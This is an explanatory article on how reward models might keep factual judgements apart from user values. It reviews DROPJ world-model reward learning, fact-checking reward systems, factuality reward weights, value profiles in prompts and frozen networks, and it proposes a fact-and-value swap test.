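Training on comparisons does not force a network to keep facts and values apart, so developers may have to separate them. They can train a model on the facts first and hold what it learned fixed, give factual questions to a separate checker, write the values into the prompt, or freeze the part of the network that stores the facts.

### Learning a reward inside a fixed world model

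Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, present a method called DROPJ for tasks where learning by trial and error would be dangerous. They tested it on a car-racing game, in four steps:

1. A neural world model, which encodes each image as a short list of numbers, learns from recordings of past driving, without any rewards.
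2. A user drives inside this learned simulator for a few minutes and makes some mistakes on purpose.
3. The user watches pairs of short clips from those drives and judges whether the car was safe in each. If it was safe in both, the user also picks the better clip. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. To drive in the real game, the car simulates many sequences of actions in the world model, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first few actions and plans again.

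The world model stays fixed after the first step, so the user's feedback changes only the reward.

The paper calls the safety answers justifications and uses them to set the training target. With bare comparisons, the target probability for the preferred clip is always 1. In DROPJ it is 1 if the other clip was unsafe, and 0.75 if both were safe and the user liked one more. With a target of 0.75, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the preferred clip's total reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. With a target of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes rewards further apart for differences in safety than for differences in speed. However, the justification affects only the target, so the network still has to learn from the clips that the grass was the problem.

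Among the methods compared with DROPJ, ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the game's true score, averaged about 2,800 points but drove on grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training. An earlier method, ReQueST, also learns inside a world model, but a computer generates the clips by optimisation. The user of its best version had to wait about four hours for the clips, while the DROPJ user drove for five minutes.

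After 500 answers, DROPJ's car drove on grass significantly less than cars trained on comparisons alone, but it scored significantly lower than the version with an "equally good" button because it slowed down for turns. The safety questions added about half a second per answer. A model trained on a second person's answers averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass. This is good evidence that the safety questions help in this game, but it comes from two labellers and ten test drives per model.

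In a harder version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave each kind of danger its own target. Lowering the pothole target from 1 to 0.95 made the car stay on the road but hit more potholes, while lowering the grass target did the opposite. The user reported which danger was present, but the researchers decided how much each one mattered.

Users' forecasts could still get into the reward. In the harder game, users marked down clips where the car was approaching an obstacle, even if it didn't hit anything before the clip ended. DROPJ has no separate value function for such expectations, so if the car later got better brakes, the reward would still penalize approaching obstacles even after developers corrected the world model.

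Users could also skip a pair. Of 600 pairs that two people labelled, both skipped 172, because of visible simulator glitches, ambiguous scenes and other problems. Skipping keeps the simulator's errors out of the reward data, but it also discards evidence that could improve the world model. RENEW collects this evidence by asking which clip is more realistic.

The method still depends on a good enough world model. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce turns, but DROPJ's car still drove well. With 10 drives, the car could hardly drive. Both times the researchers collected new feedback inside the weaker simulator, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers replace the world model and keep the old reward.

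### Checking facts separately

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that adds the results of separate checks to the score of an ordinary reward model:

score = λ × preference score + Σ wᵢ × result of check i

A language model first decides which checks a request needs. To check facts, it finds the claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. To check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, it writes and runs a short program. The reward model and the checkers stay fixed, but developers can use their combined score to train a language model.

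The reward model alone averaged 56.5 per cent accuracy across three benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of two responses. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5 per cent. On a benchmark that includes factual errors, removing the factual check lowered accuracy from 73.1 to 54.0 per cent. Adding a search engine lowered the overall average slightly, to 70.3 per cent, perhaps because it returned irrelevant material. The best version took its evidence from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, so its factual check is only as reliable as that model's beliefs.

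Peng and colleagues set λ and every w to 1. The effect of this choice depends on the scale of the preference score. Suppose the preference score is 0.8 higher for a charming false answer than for a true one, and the checker's score is 1 higher for the true one. The true answer then wins by 0.2. If the preference scores were twice as large, the false answer would win by 0.6, although neither model's ranking would have changed. The sum may also count truth twice, because the preference score may already reflect it. The people whose choices trained that score presumably tried to avoid false answers.

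Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, show how much the weights matter. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the reward

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × J

where T is the number of factual claims in an answer and F is the number that a checker, VeriScore, finds support for on the web. J is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

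| λ (detail) | μ (overall quality) | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the most accurate answers had the lowest win rate, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

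The choice of the weight λ is a value judgement. Suppose one answer makes 9 claims, all supported, another makes 49 claims, of which 39 are supported, and J is the same for both. With λ at 0.01, the short answer scores 0.92 and the long one 0.82. With λ at 0.1, they score 1.13 and 1.15, so the long answer wins, although the checker's findings have not changed. Someone has to decide whether 30 more supported claims are worth 10 unsupported ones, and that decision may differ between a pub quiz and a question about medicines. Chen and colleagues call two of their settings reasonable, depending on whether one prefers more accurate and relevant answers or more detailed ones.

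The gains may not be robust. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not fully reproduce the published results for this method or any of four others. In a common test, none of the five substantially improved on the untrained model. They could run Chen and colleagues' method for only a tenth of the original training steps, so this is weak evidence against it.

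Their evidence about the checker is stronger. Two people labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. VeriScore treats a true claim as false if the search results contain no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that gave long answers. A separate checker keeps raters' mistaken beliefs out of the factual part of the score but adds its own errors.

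### Stating the values in the prompt

Developers can also describe the user's values in the prompt and leave the reward model's parameters alone. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *EVALUESTEER*. They took 18 value profiles from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and similar topics. They combined these with 16 style profiles, which cover whether a user likes answers long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. This produced 288 users. Six models, some of them trained reward models and others language models acting as judges, had to pick the response each user would prefer.

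The best model's accuracy rose from 42 per cent without a profile to about 75 per cent with a full one, which contains about 200 statements of values, most of them irrelevant to the question. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent, partly because the researchers had kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly in this condition. The comparison still suggests that the models' main difficulty was finding the relevant value in a long profile.

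When one response matched the user's values, the other matched her preferred style, and the prompt didn't give either priority, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the profile contained four statements of each kind. Asking a model to reason before answering sometimes helped. GPT-4.1 Mini at first chose a response that affirmed faith for a user who had said God was not important in her life, but chose a secular one after reasoning about her profile.

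A more basic problem is that the benchmark mixes factual claims with values. One example survey item from Ghate and colleagues is "Immigrants increase crime rates". Whether someone agrees may reflect their values, but the statement is a factual claim. A reward model that faithfully follows a profile with such items will favour answers that match the user's factual beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. Developers who want to change only the values would have to remove these items from the profile or tell the model to treat them as the user's beliefs.

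### Freezing the pretrained network

Freezing the pretrained network prevents the problem in the gradient example, where a comparison about tone also raised the network's probability that a claim was true. The score is still r = w · h, but training adjusts only the reward head's weights w. The numbers h that the network computes for a given text stay the same, and so does any factual knowledge in them.

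*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites a large literature reporting that linear probes can read truth from a language model's activations. The reward head could do the same, but training on comparisons will not necessarily give truth the right weight.

Suppose two of the numbers are the network's probability that a claim is true and a measure of how widely people believe it. A true but little-known claim has the values 0.9 and 0.2, and a popular myth has 0.1 and 0.9. If raters often believe popular myths, the head may learn weights of 1 and 2. The true claim then scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and the myth scores 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose the myth 65 per cent of the time. Freezing has kept the network's own probability for the myth at 0.1, but the reward model still gives the myth the higher score.

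The head may not be able to separate factual judgements from opinions either. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) studies a single "Judgment Axis" and tests its influence on both factual yes-or-no questions and arguments about debatable social issues. If one direction in the network affects both, a head that weights it would reward factual judgements and opinions together. The choice of layer may matter too. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* finds that a judgement becomes readable before the late layers, where instructions about how to express it disrupt it. Reward heads usually read the last layer, so an earlier layer might give them a cleaner signal.

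What frozen features represent can also change after training. DROPJ's reward network uses features from its frozen world model. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. The score no longer tracked what the user cared about, even though no parameter had changed.

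### Swapping facts and values

A test for any of these systems is to change a fact while keeping the values the same, then change the values while keeping the facts the same. Take this prompt:

"The train costs £40 and takes four hours. The flight costs £90 and takes two. I care most about saving money."

One variation swaps the two prices. The other keeps the original prices but ends with "I care most about saving time." After each version, the reward model scores pairs of answers to three questions. The table shows which answer should score higher.

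| Question | Original | Prices swapped | Priority changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is cheaper? | Train | Flight | Train |
| Which should I take? | Train | Flight | Flight |
| At the station, should I take a slow £5 bus or a fast £30 taxi? | Bus | Bus | Taxi |

The recommendation changes from train to flight in both variations, so it cannot show whether the model has responded to a fact or a value. The other questions can, because changing the user's priority should not affect which option the model treats as cheaper, and changing the train and flight prices should not affect the choice between the bus and the taxi.

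The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is more informative than which answer scores higher. If the correct answer, "the train is cheaper", scores 2 points higher than the alternative for a user who wants to save money but only 0.5 higher for one who wants to save time, values are affecting a factual judgement even though the correct answer scores higher both times.

A change in wording alone may also shift the scores, so the test needs a control, such as changing the name of the destination. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this sensitivity. It rewrites the preferred response to neutralise features such as formatting and tone while preserving its content, then records how much its lead in score changes and whether the other response now scores higher. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language models to rewrite one attribute of an answer while changing the others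 as little as possible, and acknowledges that such rewrites are imperfect. Fixed templates like the travel prompt are safer, because a language model asked to change someone's values might also change a fact.

Stating the prices in the prompt tests whether the model uses the facts it is given, but not whether it retains facts it has already learned. To test retention, developers could leave out the prices and ask about two real routes, one where the train is cheaper and one where the flight is. They could then repeat the test after training the reward model on new preferences.

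Researchers have run parts of this test. Ghate and colleagues changed users' values but did not check whether factual judgements stayed the same. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) covers the factual side in the game Crafter by altering part of the game's state, such as whether a diamond is present, and recording how a value function with frozen parameters responds. If the network had learned only that diamonds go with reward, adding one would raise the predicted value whether or not the agent could collect it.

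Smolin and Wilder (2026) come closest to the full test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer a language model's beliefs from its choices and also study how well it follows payoffs stated in its instructions, which stand in for values. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. But nobody seems to have published both halves of the test for a reward model.
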